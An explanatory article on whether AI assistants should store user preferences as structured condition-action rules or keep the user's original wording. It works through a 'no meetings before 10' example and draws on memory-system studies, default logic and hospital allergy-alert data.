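# Storing User Preferences as Condition-Action Rules: What Rigidity Costs and When to Keep the Original Words

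## What does it mean to store a preference as a condition and an action?

An AI assistant built on a large language model starts each conversation without any information from earlier ones. A preference the user stated last week affects this week's work only if other software saved a record of it and supplies that record to the model. Developers call this software the assistant's memory. Much of what it stores is preferences, such as a favourite radio station, a dislike of long emails, or a limit on when meetings may start.

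A system can store a preference as a *free-text record*, which is ordinary sentences in the user's own words or a paraphrase. It can also use a *condition-action schema*, a record with fixed fields for when the preference applies, what to do then, and any exceptions. Email filters follow the condition-action pattern: if a message comes from this address, move it to that folder.

The survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a personalised agent's behaviour as a policy π(aₜ | sₜ, hₜ, pᵤ). The agent's next action aₜ depends on the state of the outside world sₜ, the agent's internal state hₜ, and a representation pᵤ of user u's preferences. This representation can be a list of numbers or a passage of text. The choice between a rule and a sentence arises only for text, because nobody can read a preference off a list of numbers. The survey also separates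 explicit preferences, which users state, from implicit ones, which the agent infers from behaviour. The choice matters most for explicit preferences, because the user supplied wording that the record can keep or lose.

### The path from a remark to an action

*CarMem* (Kirmayr, Stappen and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory for an in-car voice assistant at BMW. In its example, a driver mentions enjoying a radio station named SonicSphere 101.5 and asks for a reminder to buy tickets to a concert of music from a favourite film, Star Wars. After the conversation, a language model performs *extraction*, which turns what was said into stored records. It fills in a form with 41 detailed categories, grouped under 11 subcategories and 4 main ones. The station goes under "preferred radio station", but the form has no category for films, so the taste for Star Wars is not stored.

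Before storing a new preference, the model compares it with those already in the same category. It then adds the new preference, skips it as a duplicate, or replaces an old one with it. When the driver later says "I'm bored. Play some radio", the system uses embeddings (numerical representations of text that place similar meanings near each other) to retrieve the stored preferences closest in meaning to that request. The assistant then acts on those preferences.

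A preference can get lost or distorted at each of these steps. Kirmayr and colleagues tested extraction with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on 500 synthetic conversations that each contained exactly one preference. The model extracted nothing from 6% of them and more than one preference from 12%. Its F1 score, which combines how many of the preferences it found with how many of its findings were right, was .94 for the 4 main categories and .78 for the 41 detailed ones. Newer models may well do better, but most of the errors were between closely related categories, and finer forms have more of those.

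*Decision Context* (2026), a study of behavioural memory for agents, points out that a formatting rule such as "include USD" has no embedding similarity to the questions it should govern, so a search by meaning will miss it. Even when a search finds a record, the agent can fail to apply it. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) describes an agent that remembers a user's pollen allergy but ignores it when planning a spring outing. Applying a record is therefore a separate step from finding it. Below, *reader* means whatever applies the record, whether program code or a language model.

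### Forms a record can take

*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows one correction to a coding agent in several forms. The user had complained, "You left debug files again. Clean them before stopping." A *verbatim record* would keep those exact words. Mem0, a memory system that extracts short facts from conversations, paraphrased the complaint as roughly "the user prefers cleanup of debug files before the agent finalises a coding task". Zhou and colleagues' own system produced a structured rule that applies when a task may create files in the workspace and requires the agent to inspect the final workspace before finishing.

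The paraphrase dropped the word "again", so it no longer shows that the problem had happened before. It also turned an order into a preference. The structured rule added a condition the user never stated, that the task may create files. This condition is a sensible guess by the extracting model.

Fields alone do not make a condition-action schema. Amazon's cloud division documents a commercial format in AWS's *User preference memory strategy*, and the database company Neo4j documents another in Neo4j's *Store and revise a user preference*. On the research side, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, trained a model to write memory as one-line statements of belief about the user, and *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a memory of behavioural rules for teams of agents. Their fields differ a good deal:

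| Format | Fields in the record | Place for an exception |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | context, preference, categories | none listed |
| Neo4j | category, preference, context, confidence; optional link to the thing it applies to | none listed |
| Lu and colleagues | claim, evidence, scope, status | none of its own; scope can narrow a claim |
| *Remembering Is Not Enough* | rule body, conditions for use, conditions for avoidance | conditions for avoidance |
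| Zhou and colleagues | requested behaviour, scope, conditions, exceptions, supporting feedback | exceptions |

Both commercial formats store the content of a preference in a single text field. Neo4j's worked example stores a budget for walking shoes as the phrase "Spend at most USD 60", and later marks it as superseded by a phrase with USD 80. Although the record has labels and braces, an *exception clause*, the part of a preference that begins with "unless" or "except", would have to be written into that phrase as free text, where no program can find it without interpreting the text.

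Some systems also keep the user's original words. Kirmayr and colleagues store the driver's sentence ("I really enjoy SonicSphere 101.5") next to the extracted value ("SonicSphere 101.5"). This is a *hybrid record*, which keeps both the structured form and the user's words. AWS keeps the conversation as timestamped events that nobody can alter, but in a short-term store separate from the long-term preference records.

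### "No meetings before 10"

Suppose a user tells a scheduling assistant: "No meetings before 10, please, unless it's urgent for a client." This sentence will serve as the running example. A hasty paraphrase might read:

> The user prefers not to have meetings before 10 a.m.

The exception has gone. A more careful paraphrase would keep it, but nothing in the form of a paraphrase forces the extracting model to look for one. A schema with an exception field does at least put the question:

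```
trigger:    a meeting request arrives
condition:  the meeting starts earlier than 10:00
action:     decline
exception:  the organiser is a client AND the matter is urgent
```

In logical notation, for a meeting request m:

decline(m) if and only if start(m) < 10:00 and not (client(organiser(m)) and urgent(m))

For most meeting requests, the rule will do what the user's sentence asks, but it omits or changes some of the meaning. It omits "please", which may be mere politeness or may signal a wish that the assistant can weigh against other things. The schema has no field for the strength of a preference. The rule also changes the meaning of "for a client": the user described who needs the meeting, while the rule tests who organises it. If a colleague calls a 9 o'clock meeting because a client's website is down, the sentence allows the meeting but the rule declines it. Finally, the rule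 applies "no meetings" only to incoming requests, although the user's words also cover meetings that the assistant proposes to other people.

The rule also contains things the user never said. Declining is one of several possible actions, and offering 10:30 instead would respect the user's sentence just as well. The rule also turns 10 into a clock time, so somebody has to pick a time zone when the user travels.

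"Urgent" became a yes-or-no field, but calendar invitations rarely say whether they are urgent, so a model would probably fill it in. AWS's *Structured metadata for long-term memories* describes a product that works this way. The developer describes a field in plain language and can restrict it to a fixed set of up to ten values. The model then infers the value from the conversation, even if nobody stated it. In one example, a customer writes that a billing hold has taken down a production system, and the model labels the record "critical" in priority and "frustrated" in sentiment. These labels look exact, but they are the model's judgements.

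*Decision Context* observes that when a user's query arrives, an agent cannot yet evaluate rules that depend on tool data. For example, the assistant may learn that the organiser is a client only after looking up the address in a contact list. The paper proposes searching the memory again as the agent gathers information, and adding newly relevant rules between tool calls.

### Code or a language model as reader

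How rigid a stored rule is depends on what applies it as well as how it is written. Program code evaluates the formula in the four lines and gives the same answer to the same inputs every time. It refuses a request for 9:59, accepts one for 10:00, and refuses the colleague with the stricken client. A language model that receives the four lines as text in its instructions may take the colleague's reason into account and accept the meeting. It may also fail to apply the exception, or stop following the whole rule in a long session.

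Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses both code and a model to read its rules. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) shows a rule file with a field that lists file paths, followed by a prose instruction that certain handlers must validate their input. According to Anthropic's product documentation, code matches the paths and removes the field before loading the rule, so the model reads only the prose. This makes the condition strict but leaves the action open to interpretation. Even a strict condition can fail, because if a formatting mistake makes the field unreadable, the software loads the rule as if it had no condition.

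Anthropic's documentation describes instruction files as context for the model, not as configuration that the software enforces. For enforcement, the company offers hooks, which are handlers that the surrounding program runs at set events, such as just before the model uses a tool. A hook can block the action whatever the model decides. But two of the five types of hook start automatically and then leave the decision to a model. A scheduling assistant could work the same way, using code to check the start time of every request and a model to judge urgency only for the early ones.

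Zhou and colleagues' system checks a rule in code only if the rule holds everywhere, has no conditions or exceptions, and requires something directly computable: required fields in a structured reply, a word limit, or an exact match with a given value. A language model checks rules that need interpretation, using a written specification of what counts as compliance. A rule that is clear but has no reliable check stays in use as guidance, and an ambiguous rule stays inactive. The 10 o'clock preference would not qualify for a check in code because it has both a condition and an exception. These checks only test the agent's conduct, and the agent itself, a language model, reads the rules as text in any case.

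### Misfires and their price

A stored rule *misfires* when it applies to a case outside its purpose (over-inclusion) or fails to apply to a case within it (under-inclusion). The refusal to the colleague is over-inclusion. For under-inclusion, suppose the user wants quiet mornings and is asked to a 10:00 meeting across town, which means leaving home at 8:30. The rule does not apply, even though the trip disrupts the quiet morning. Both judgments assume a purpose that the user never stated. The actual reason may be that the user sleeps late, writes best before 10, or takes a child to school, in which case leaving at 8:30 is a different kind of problem.

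A *hard constraint* is a preference that the user wants followed whatever else is at stake, rather than weighed against other aims. In the test data of Kirmayr and colleagues, a driver looking for a restaurant adds that it must be kosher. That reads as a hard constraint, while enjoying a radio station plainly is not one. The extracted value "kosher" leaves out the "must", which would survive only in the driver's sentence. A preference with an exception can still be a hard constraint, since the user may want it followed without fail outside the exception. The wording of the 10 o'clock preference doesn't settle whether it is a hard constraint.

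*Rigidity cost* is the loss from following a stored rule in cases its writer did not foresee, plus the effort of writing the rule's conditions. *Discretion cost* is the loss from a reader interpreting loose text wrongly, inconsistently or not at all. The forgotten pollen allergy is a discretion cost. So is a behaviour that Anthropic's documentation warns about, in which a model given two contradictory instructions may pick one arbitrarily.

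Explicit rules can reduce the problems caused by leaving decisions to discretion, and there is evidence that they do. But they have three drawbacks. Rules misfire in situations nobody anticipated. Users may not be able to state the conditions a schema requires. And replacing a user's wording with fields can discard useful vagueness, because ordinary words such as "urgent" leave open how they apply to unforeseen cases, a property philosophers of law call *open texture*.

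## What do structured rules do better than free text?

Structured rules have four main advantages over free text. An exception with its own field is harder to lose. A written criterion lets software check whether the agent complied. The system can use a rule's condition to decide when to show the rule to the agent. Software can also compare fields, which makes conflicts and outdated preferences easier to find. Experiments with AI agents have found large gains from rules, but most changed several things at once, so it is hard to say how much of the gain comes from structure.

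### Exceptions with a field of their own

A model can easily lose an exception when it shortens text. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) catalogues side constraints, standing instructions such as showing the user a draft email before sending it. An agent can drop them when software condenses a long conversation. The hasty paraphrase of the 10 o'clock preference lost its exception in much the same way.

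Petrov, Gusak and colleagues (2026), in *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory*, describe a schema as a contract about what a system must remember. They work at xmemory, which sells such a system. A developer can tell a summarising model to keep every exception, but no software checks whether it did. If the exception is a required field, software can detect an empty field as an error, then try again, ask the user, or record the value as unknown. For the 10 o'clock preference, this would distinguish a user who said "no exceptions" from one who never mentioned any, a difference that a paraphrase usually loses.

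The memory in *Remembering Is Not Enough* also handles a rule's conditions separately from its instruction. One step checks whether the rule's scope fits the task, another checks its content for faults, and a third generalises its conditions for use. Such a system can change when a rule applies without rewriting the instruction.

But a filled field can still be wrong. Petrov and colleagues tested extraction on insurance claims, where each claim produces several objects (the policy, the incident, each insured item) with several fields each. Their best configuration reached an F1 score of 97.5% on single fields. It got every field right in 90.4% of objects, and every object right in only 62.7% of claims. The reason is that errors multiply:

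P(record correct) = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₘ

Here qᵢ is the probability that field i is correct, given that all earlier fields are correct. If every q is 0.97, a record with 20 fields is fully correct about 54% of the time. The 10 o'clock rule, which has four fields, would be fully correct about 89% of the time.

Retrying helps if the system can detect which fields are wrong. A second attempt at every wrong field would make the record with 20 fields correct about 98% of the time, but only if the system detected every error. It will detect a missing exception, but probably not a field that says "the organiser is a client" when the user meant that the matter concerns a client. In the insurance test, the company's multi-step pipeline beat a single pass by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which got 61.7% of claims fully right, by less than the variation between runs.

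### Remembering a preference and acting on it

Keeping a preference intact helps only if the agent uses it. *Know It, Act on It* measured how often agents ignore stored preferences, using 1,000 preferences from 50 synthetic users. For each preference, one question tested whether the agent could recall it ("Do I have any seasonal allergies?"), and a separate task, such as planning a spring picnic, required the agent to apply it. A judging model compared the agent's plan with one made by the same underlying model without any memory.

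The best of the 16 systems, Claude 4.6 Sonnet given the whole conversation history, acted on about two-thirds of the preferences it could recall. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, acted on 16.3%, or 54.6% when Mem0 supplied it with extracted facts. On average, the systems acted on health preferences least often, although mistakes there can do the most harm.

The researchers then reran 722 cases in which the agent with Mem0 had recalled a preference but failed to act on it. Giving the agent the original conversation passage fixed 30.7% of them. Another 53.0% needed a plain statement of the preference, such as "This user has a pollen allergy". In the remaining 16.2%, the agent failed to act on the preference even when given the plain statement.

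So ordinary text fixed about five in six failures once the agent was given the right text. This result supports using short, clear records instead of long conversations, but it doesn't show that structured fields work better than sentences. Structure might still help by delivering the record at the right time, or by catching cases where the agent has read the preference but not followed it.

### Checking whether the agent complied

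Zhou and colleagues studied this failure to comply in coding agents. They collected 32 long transcripts from about two months of one user's daily work and found 142 cases in which an agent had violated something the user asked for. They turned 19 of these into test tasks, removed the relevant preference from each prompt, and wrote 29 checks on cleanup, workflow and style. They used the other 123 cases to build the agents' memories.

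Across six models, agents that received only the task satisfied 31.6% of the checks. This rose to 42.5% with memories retrieved by Mem0, 54.0% with only the relevant preferences written as sentences, and 55.0% with all the user's preferences written as sentences. Agents scored highest, at 70.1%, when they received the same relevant preferences as scoped rules and a checker tested the result.

Both of the first two conditions used free text, so fields cannot explain the rise from 42.5% to 55.0%. The researchers wrote their sentences by hand, and these were presumably clearer than Mem0's paraphrases. Mem0 also supplied at most five memories at a time. Two changes may have contributed to the further rise to 70.1%. The rules stated when they applied and what counted as compliance, and the checker used those statements to judge the agent's work. The diagnostic cannot separate the effects of these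 changes. Zhou and colleagues also based it on a single user, to avoid mixing different people's preferences, and they warn that the percentages reflect what this user cared about.

Their larger experiment shows more about what each part contributes. Simulated users corrected an agent during learning tasks. The researchers then froze its memory and tested the agent on new tasks without further corrections. They used ClawArena, a benchmark where the information available to the agent changes as it works, and travel-planning tasks from the MemoryArena benchmark. The strongest competing memory was PGMem, which links a user's traits and memories in a graph. The table gives the percentage of test rounds with at least one violated preference.

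| Model and benchmark | PGMem | All learned rules, as text | Relevant rules, as text | Relevant rules with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, ClawArena | 73.6 | 54.6 | 49.8 | 34.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ClawArena | 81.5 | 58.7 | 55.5 | 39.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, ClawArena | 88.1 | 86.3 | 84.7 | 68.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, MemoryArena | 36.5 | 16.8 | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, MemoryArena | 15.6 | 16.9 | 14.1 | 12.6 |
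| Claude Haiku 4.5, MemoryArena | 32.7 | 18.2 | 17.2 | 14.5 |

Selecting the relevant rules cut violations by 1.0 to 4.8 percentage points. Adding the checker, which could block an action or send work back to the agent for revision, cut them by another 15 to 16 points on ClawArena but only 0.7 to 2.7 on MemoryArena. Task scores stayed close to those of the best competing methods, so the agents did not do worse work in order to follow preferences.

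The gap between PGMem and the learned rules shown as text is harder to interpret. It ranges from a gain of nearly 23 points to a small loss. Some of it may come from storing conditions and exceptions with each rule, but the two systems also differ in how they decide what to learn and how they handle later corrections. The results also varied a lot between the three simulated users, with a standard deviation of almost 19 points in one case.

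The checker is therefore the best-supported source of improvement, at least on ClawArena. A checker needs a criterion for compliance, which a structured rule can supply. But when a rule has conditions or exceptions, the checker is a language model that reads the criterion as text, so it might do nearly as well with a plain sentence such as "Remove temporary files before stopping." Neither the diagnostic nor the larger experiment included a checker that used plain sentences, so these results don't show how much the fields add.

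Checkers also sometimes lack the evidence they need. For example, a checker can tell whether an agent preserved a comment in a file only if it has the file's contents from before the edit. Without them, it returns "unknown" and does not block the agent's work.

### Showing a rule when it matters

A condition can determine when the system shows a rule as well as when the rule applies. *Decision Context* describes a system, forge_dc, that works this way. A model turns each correction into a command, then identifies the point in the agent's earlier work where the command would have prevented the mistake. The system links the command to that point. When a later task reaches a similar point, the system adds the command to the agent's instructions.

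This way, the agent sees most rules only when it needs them. The system supplied an average of 159 tokens (words or fragments of words) of memory per query, compared with 1,705 for naive retrieval, which searches chunks of old conversations and pastes in the closest matches.

The researchers tested it on 71 scenarios about financial analysis and customer support. In each one, an agent received corrections while working on one company, Acme, and then had to apply them to another, Beta. The agent's tools returned scripted results, so every memory design faced the same evidence. A language model scored the answers against a rubric. *Decision Context* reports these average scores:

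| Type of scenario | Number | No memory | Naive retrieval | forge_dc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional activation | 12 | 8% | 53% | 95% |
| Scope precision | 8 | 50% | 65% | 96% |
| Exception handling | 3 | 67% | 67% | 100% |
| All scenarios | 71 | 10% | 55% | 95% |

The most relevant result for condition-action schemas is the one on conditional activation, which tests whether a rule is applied in the right circumstances. The result on exceptions is much weaker than it looks. An agent with no memory passed two of the three scenarios, so the whole difference comes from the third. A simpler design that searched annotated chunks of conversation, without compiled rules, also passed the third.

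Memory can also make an agent worse if the agent applies a correction where it doesn't belong. In one scenario designed to test this negative transfer, an agent with no memory scored 100%, while the researchers' four earlier designs scored 40%, 0%, 0% and 0%. One of those designs put some of its rules into every task under a heading that labelled them mandatory. But naive retrieval, which had no rules, also failed most of the time, so irrelevant text can mislead an agent even when it isn't written as a rule. forge_dc, which uses triggers, scored 100% on this scenario, but 40% on one about conditions and 65% on one about scope.

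The score rose from 55% to 95% in stages, but these stages do not isolate the effect of structure. The researchers added annotations, then a graph that linked related events, then lessons drawn from the agent's own errors. The final stage added compiled rules, conflict handling and triggers together, and raised the score from 82% to 95%. The same team built the benchmark, the scoring rubrics and all five designs, which makes it more likely that the tests suit the system. Still, the result was similar on five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI, with scores between 93% and 97%.

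Some of the gain may come from phrasing. The researchers noticed that agents often ignored raw corrections but followed the same kind of advice when a model rewrote it as a command. Free text can also contain commands. The user's complaint about debug files included one before Mem0 paraphrased it.

Another test in *Decision Context* comes closer to comparing rules with the user's own words. It used 54 scenarios and kept the original conversation in the agent's context. The agent scored 69% with the conversation alone and 90% with the rules added. The difference was largest in scenarios where the lesson came from failed tool calls and the user had said nothing about it. In those, the agent scored 0% with the conversation alone and above 80% with the rules added. If all ten scenarios of that type were among the 54, they would account for about 15 of the 21 points, and the advantage of adding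 rules for preferences that users stated would be fairly small.

### Updates and conflicts

When users change their minds, a store of separate sentences can keep both the old preference and the new one. *User as Code* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a user who says "I love cilantro" and later "I actually hate cilantro". If both sentences stay in the store, a search may return either.

Fields make overlapping preferences easier to handle. Suppose the user with the 10 o'clock preference later says, "From now on, Fridays can start at 9." If both records have fields for the day and the earliest start time, a program can detect the overlap and apply the newer record on Fridays. With free text, a language model has to find the older sentence and work out which preference applies on which days.

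In Zhou and colleagues' system, a model compares each new correction with the existing rules and decides whether to revise a rule, replace it or add a new one. It removes a requirement only if the user explicitly takes it back. A request to "be detailed this time" doesn't change a stored preference for short answers, but "from now on, be more detailed" does. The system also keeps each exception attached to its rule. If it stored them separately, a later search could find the rule and miss the exception.

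To handle conflicting preferences from different people, a system needs a record of who said what. In *Decision Context*, one colleague wants revenue reported by a measure called QRR and another by ARR. The forge_dc system keeps both rules and marks them as conflicting. If the person asking has a preference, it follows that one. Otherwise it picks the rule that more corrections support, and if neither has more support, it applies neither. On a scenario with three users, naive retrieval scored 0%, while all three designs that stored events in a graph with links to the people involved scored 100%.

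The advantage is smaller for changes over time. Naive retrieval scored 81% on these nine scenarios. The next three designs, with progressively more structure, scored between 69% and 79%, and only forge_dc beat naive retrieval, at 97%. But forge_dc scored 75% on a scenario about an evolving preference where two simpler designs scored 100%.

Petrov and colleagues tested updates on invented records about companies, students, patients and bank clients. In these records, people changed jobs, and a company changed its name and later dissolved. The researchers repeated some questions after each change. Their system reached an F1 score of 97.1%, against 80.2% to 87.2% for the other memory products. The test is weak evidence of which part of the design made the difference, because the records are facts about organisations rather than preferences, and the company that makes the system ran the comparison.

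### Checks that run without a question

Structured records also let ordinary code detect a problem that nobody asked about. In Li's main example, a user mentions a severe penicillin allergy in March 2024, then logs a prescription for amoxicillin, a drug in the penicillin family, in January 2025. A search by meaning could easily miss the connection, because a message about a sinus infection has little in common with one about an allergy.

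Li's system first saves each fact as a sentence and never overwrites it. From time to time, a model turns the accumulated facts into typed Python objects, which are records whose fields hold particular kinds of value, such as dates or numbers. Each medication and each allergy gets a field for its drug class. A short program then compares them:

alert if drug_class(medication) = drug_class(allergy)

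The program runs whenever the stored records change, and the warning appears at the start of the next conversation. Preferences can work the same way. If the record in Neo4j's example stored the shoe budget as a number instead of a phrase, code could compare it with a price.

The program can make the comparison without a language model, but creating the record requires one. The model had to identify amoxicillin as a penicillin and write that in the field. If it had written "antibiotic" instead, the program would have missed the conflict every time it ran. Li similarly points out that a check with faulty logic will reliably repeat the same mistake.

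On 40 scenarios that called for an unprompted warning, Li's full system caught all 40 problems and Mem0 caught 36. Without the warnings computed in advance, Li's system caught only 21, though it still had the typed records. Li concludes that the checks made the difference on this test, not the representation. In another comparison in the paper, plain facts scored 37.5%, typed records 67.5%, and typed records with checks 100%, which suggests that typing helps too. But 67.5% is hard to reconcile with 21 out of 40 (52.5%) for what seems to be the same setup. On 20 harder scenarios, the full system caught 17 problems and Mem0 caught 16, too small a difference to mean much.

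Typed records have a clearer advantage when a question requires counting. On 100 questions such as how many trips a user took in a year, Li's system answered 99% correctly and Mem0 6%. A model that could run Python over the full raw records answered all 100 correctly. Those records were already in a regular format, so the test mainly shows the value of data that code can read. On ordinary questions about past conversations, removing the typed records lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

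### Cases outside the written conditions

All of these tests score agents against conditions that somebody wrote in advance. Zhou and colleagues gave each simulated user a profile that listed preferences with their conditions and exceptions, and used the same profiles for scoring. Li planted each problem that the system was supposed to find. *Decision Context* comes closer to testing unforeseen cases, because it moves corrections to a new company and includes cases where a correction should not apply, but its designers knew about those cases when they wrote the rubrics.

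A high score therefore shows that an agent follows preferences as written, but not how it handles a situation the user never considered. If a colleague called a meeting at 9 because a client's website was down, a checker built from the four-line rule would count refusing the meeting as compliance and accepting it as a violation.

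## Why do stored rules misfire in situations nobody anticipated?

The user could fix the 10 o'clock rule by adding an exception for colleagues who call a meeting on a client's behalf. The rule would then handle that case but fail on the next one nobody had thought of. A longer list of exceptions makes some misfires rarer, but there are always more exceptions to add. Even a complete list would help only if the assistant could determine which exceptions applied.

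### Rules as generalisations

In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, Schauer (1991) summarises the view from his book *Playing by the Rules* that a rule is a generalisation that serves a purpose but usually fits it imperfectly. A restaurant's "No dogs allowed" rule is over-inclusive because it keeps out a well-behaved guide dog, and under-inclusive because it doesn't exclude bears or pigs. Similarly, a minimum driving age of 16 shuts out some responsible drivers and lets in some reckless ones.

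A waiter who goes by the purpose of a "no dogs" sign rather than its wording will admit a guide dog, but is then treating the sign as only a rule of thumb. Schauer calls a generalisation *entrenched* when people follow its wording even where that defeats its purpose, and he counts only entrenched generalisations as rules. He also describes a middle position, in which people look for the best result in each case but give some weight to the value of having a rule. Program code entrenches any condition it runs, while a language model reading the same condition could treat it in any of these three ways.

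DeCew, reviewing Schauer's book, notes that he doesn't consider a rule defective merely because it fits some cases badly. His defence of rules is largely about who gets to decide. A police officer told to ticket every driver above 55 miles an hour has less to decide than one told to make sure people drive safely. A user who says "no meetings before 10" may likewise want to stop the assistant from weighing every request, and may accept some misfires in return.

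### The 10 o'clock rule in new cases

Suppose the user lives in London and spends a winter week in Tokyo, nine hours ahead, while the rule stays on London time. The rule is over-inclusive because it makes the assistant decline every ordinary meeting that starts between 9:00 and 19:00 in Tokyo, which is the whole working day. It is also under-inclusive because it lets the assistant accept a meeting at 3:00 in the morning Tokyo time, which is 18:00 in London.

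Switching the rule to local time fixes both faults but exposes another. The assistant now accepts the London team's 14:00 meeting, which falls at 23:00 in Tokyo. The user never set an evening limit because nobody calls her that late at home. If she wants her nights free, the rule is under-inclusive here too.

Next, her child's school asks for a call at 8:30. The assistant declines because the school is not a client. This is a less obvious kind of over-inclusion. If she keeps her mornings free for writing, refusing the call serves the rule's purpose, but it is still the wrong result because her child matters more to her than a morning's work. Schauer distinguishes the purpose behind a single rule from all the reasons that bear on a decision. An assistant that knew nothing about her except why she made the rule would still refuse the call.

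Accepting the 10:00 meeting across town, described earlier, is under-inclusion if the purpose was a free morning. To prevent it, the condition could count travel time:

start(m) − travel(m) < 10:00

But if the software measures travel from her home, the repaired rule will be over-inclusive in a new way, because it will decline a 10:30 meeting next door to the hotel where she spent the night.

An assistant should probably be slower to widen a rule than to narrow it. Schauer observes that someone enforcing a "no dogs" sign seems to claim less authority by admitting a guide dog than by turning away pigs. A person who names one thing may have meant to leave others out, and a user who rules out times "before 10" has arguably said that 10 is fine. Schauer adds that this preference for narrowing depends on which mistakes one thinks are worse.

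### Why the list of exceptions never ends

Artificial intelligence researchers met the same difficulty when they tried to write common sense as logic. McCarthy (1980) called it the *qualification problem* in *Circumscription*. A rowboat can carry people across a river only if it has oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. Anyone can think of further requirements, and a rule that included them all would be almost impossible to apply.

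McCarthy illustrates this with a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat for two. He imagines a solver who proposes a bridge upstream, since the puzzle doesn't rule one out. When the questioner excludes bridges, the solver suggests a helicopter, and then a winged horse. The solver is then told the intended solution, but objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it. No wording of the puzzle would exclude every such possibility, yet most people understand the puzzle without trouble.

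Suppose somebody did finish the list for the 10 o'clock rule:

decline(m) if start(m) < 10:00 and not urgent_client(m) and not school(m) and not …

The rule would still be hard to use, for a reason Reiter (1978) illustrates in *On Reasoning by Default* with a bird called Tweety. If birds fly unless they are penguins, ostriches and so on, then concluding that Tweety flies requires a proof that she is none of these. Somebody who knows only that she is a bird can't prove that. Similarly, an assistant that receives an early invitation from an unfamiliar address can't prove that the sender isn't a client, so under strict logic it could never decline.

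Programs commonly treat anything they have no record of as false, which Reiter calls the *closed-world assumption*. This works for an airline timetable, where a traveller who sees no direct flight from Vancouver to New York can conclude that none exists. But Reiter points out that the assumption requires perfect knowledge of the subject. A contact list is much less complete, so a program will treat a client who writes from a private address as a stranger.

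### The rule as a default

Reiter's more general answer was the *default rule*, which applies in the absence of information to the contrary. Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński (2007), in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, set out its three parts: a prerequisite, one or more consistency conditions, and a conclusion. The 10 o'clock preference looks like this:

```
request(m) ∧ start(m) < 10:00  :  decline(m)
--------------------------------------------
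                 decline(m)
```

The prerequisite stands before the colon. It holds if m is a request for a meeting before 10:00. The consistency condition after the colon holds if declining m contradicts nothing else the system accepts. If both hold, the system draws the conclusion below the line and declines. The exception becomes a separate statement:

client(organiser(m)) ∧ urgent(m) → ¬decline(m)

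If the system has information that the organiser is a client and the matter is urgent, this statement implies that it should not decline. Declining would contradict this, so the default does not apply. If the system has no information about the organiser, there is no contradiction, and it declines. The system no longer has to prove that every exception is absent, and a developer can add exceptions later without changing the rule.

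The difficulty is in the consistency check. Write K for everything the system accepts. An exception e stops the default for a meeting m if:

K implies e(m), and K implies e(m) → ¬decline(m)

The check finds an exception only if K contains both the relevant fact and a statement connecting that fact to the exception. With the school's call, K may record that the organiser is a school, but it contains no statement connecting schools with accepting early calls. With the client who writes from a private address, K contains the connecting statement but not the fact that the sender is a client. In both cases declining contradicts nothing in K, so the assistant declines as if no exception existed.

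Exceptions also can't fix under-inclusion, because they only block a rule that would otherwise apply. The 23:00 call in Tokyo and the 10:00 meeting across town never satisfy the prerequisite, so they need a wider condition or a second rule, not an "unless" clause.

A second rule can conflict with the first. Suppose the user later says, "I always take calls from the school." If the system stores this as another default, an 8:30 call from the school satisfies the prerequisites of both. Brewka and colleagues illustrate this kind of conflict with a professor who is also a department chair, where professors normally teach and chairs normally do not. The logic allows two consistent sets of beliefs, one in which she teaches and one in which she doesn't, and gives no reason to prefer either. A person would see at once that the remark about the school was meant as an exception to the earlier rule,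 but the program has to be told which default takes priority.

A default conclusion may also turn out wrong after the system has acted on it. Reiter describes a travel adviser that assumes a customer is leaving from Palo Alto, plans the trip, and then learns that she is leaving from Los Angeles. The adviser has to work out which parts of the plan depended on the assumption and redo them. It can do this as long as nobody has acted on the plan. An assistant that has already turned down a client can apologise, but it can't withdraw the refusal the way a program withdraws a conclusion.

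### Allergy alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have used condition-action rules on a large scale for years. For example, prescribing software interrupts a doctor when a new drug matches an allergy in the patient's record. In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) examined all 101,492 such alerts that prescribers received in 2023 at a hospital in Birmingham, Alabama. The prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. The paper cites a systematic review that found override rates between 44% and 97% elsewhere.

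Only 9.7% of the alerts were for the drug listed as the allergy. The rest were for a different drug in the same class or a related group. Li's check for amoxicillin, described earlier, also compares drug classes. Comparing classes is right for a severe penicillin allergy, but as a general rule it covers many drugs that a particular patient can take safely.

The hospital often had evidence of this. In 70% of the alerts, the patient had received the drug before, and in 52% the patient had received it after the allergy was recorded. The alert rule had no condition that used this history. In the notation above, K implied that the patient had already taken the drug, but didn't connect that fact with withholding the alert. Masud and colleagues suggest that the hospital could perhaps safely suppress between 52% and 70% of the alerts. They presume that patients who received a drug tolerated it, which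 an earlier dose doesn't prove.

These override rates don't measure how often the alerts misfired, because doctors may override a useful alert, and Masud and colleagues did not have clinicians judge whether each override was appropriate. The doctors' most common reason, given in 42.8% of cases, was that they had noted the interaction and would take precautions. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found a similar pattern at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, where physicians overrode 92.2% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts. Their two most common reasons were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) and adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). Many of these doctors seem to have taken the warning seriously and prescribed the drug anyway.

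Doctors in Birmingham also seem to have stopped reading the alerts. They overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of those about milder ones. Some told the researchers informally that they see the alerts coming and pick a meaningless reason to dismiss them. This habit, called *alert fatigue*, extends to correct alerts, so over-inclusive rules do more harm than just wasting time on false alarms. Masud and colleagues cite earlier research linking inappropriate overrides to a sixfold increase in the risk of harm from drugs.

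The hospital rule leaves the decision to a doctor, but a scheduling rule that declines meetings automatically has nobody to override it. Its misfires would therefore not appear in a count of overrides.

### Contracts that carry themselves out

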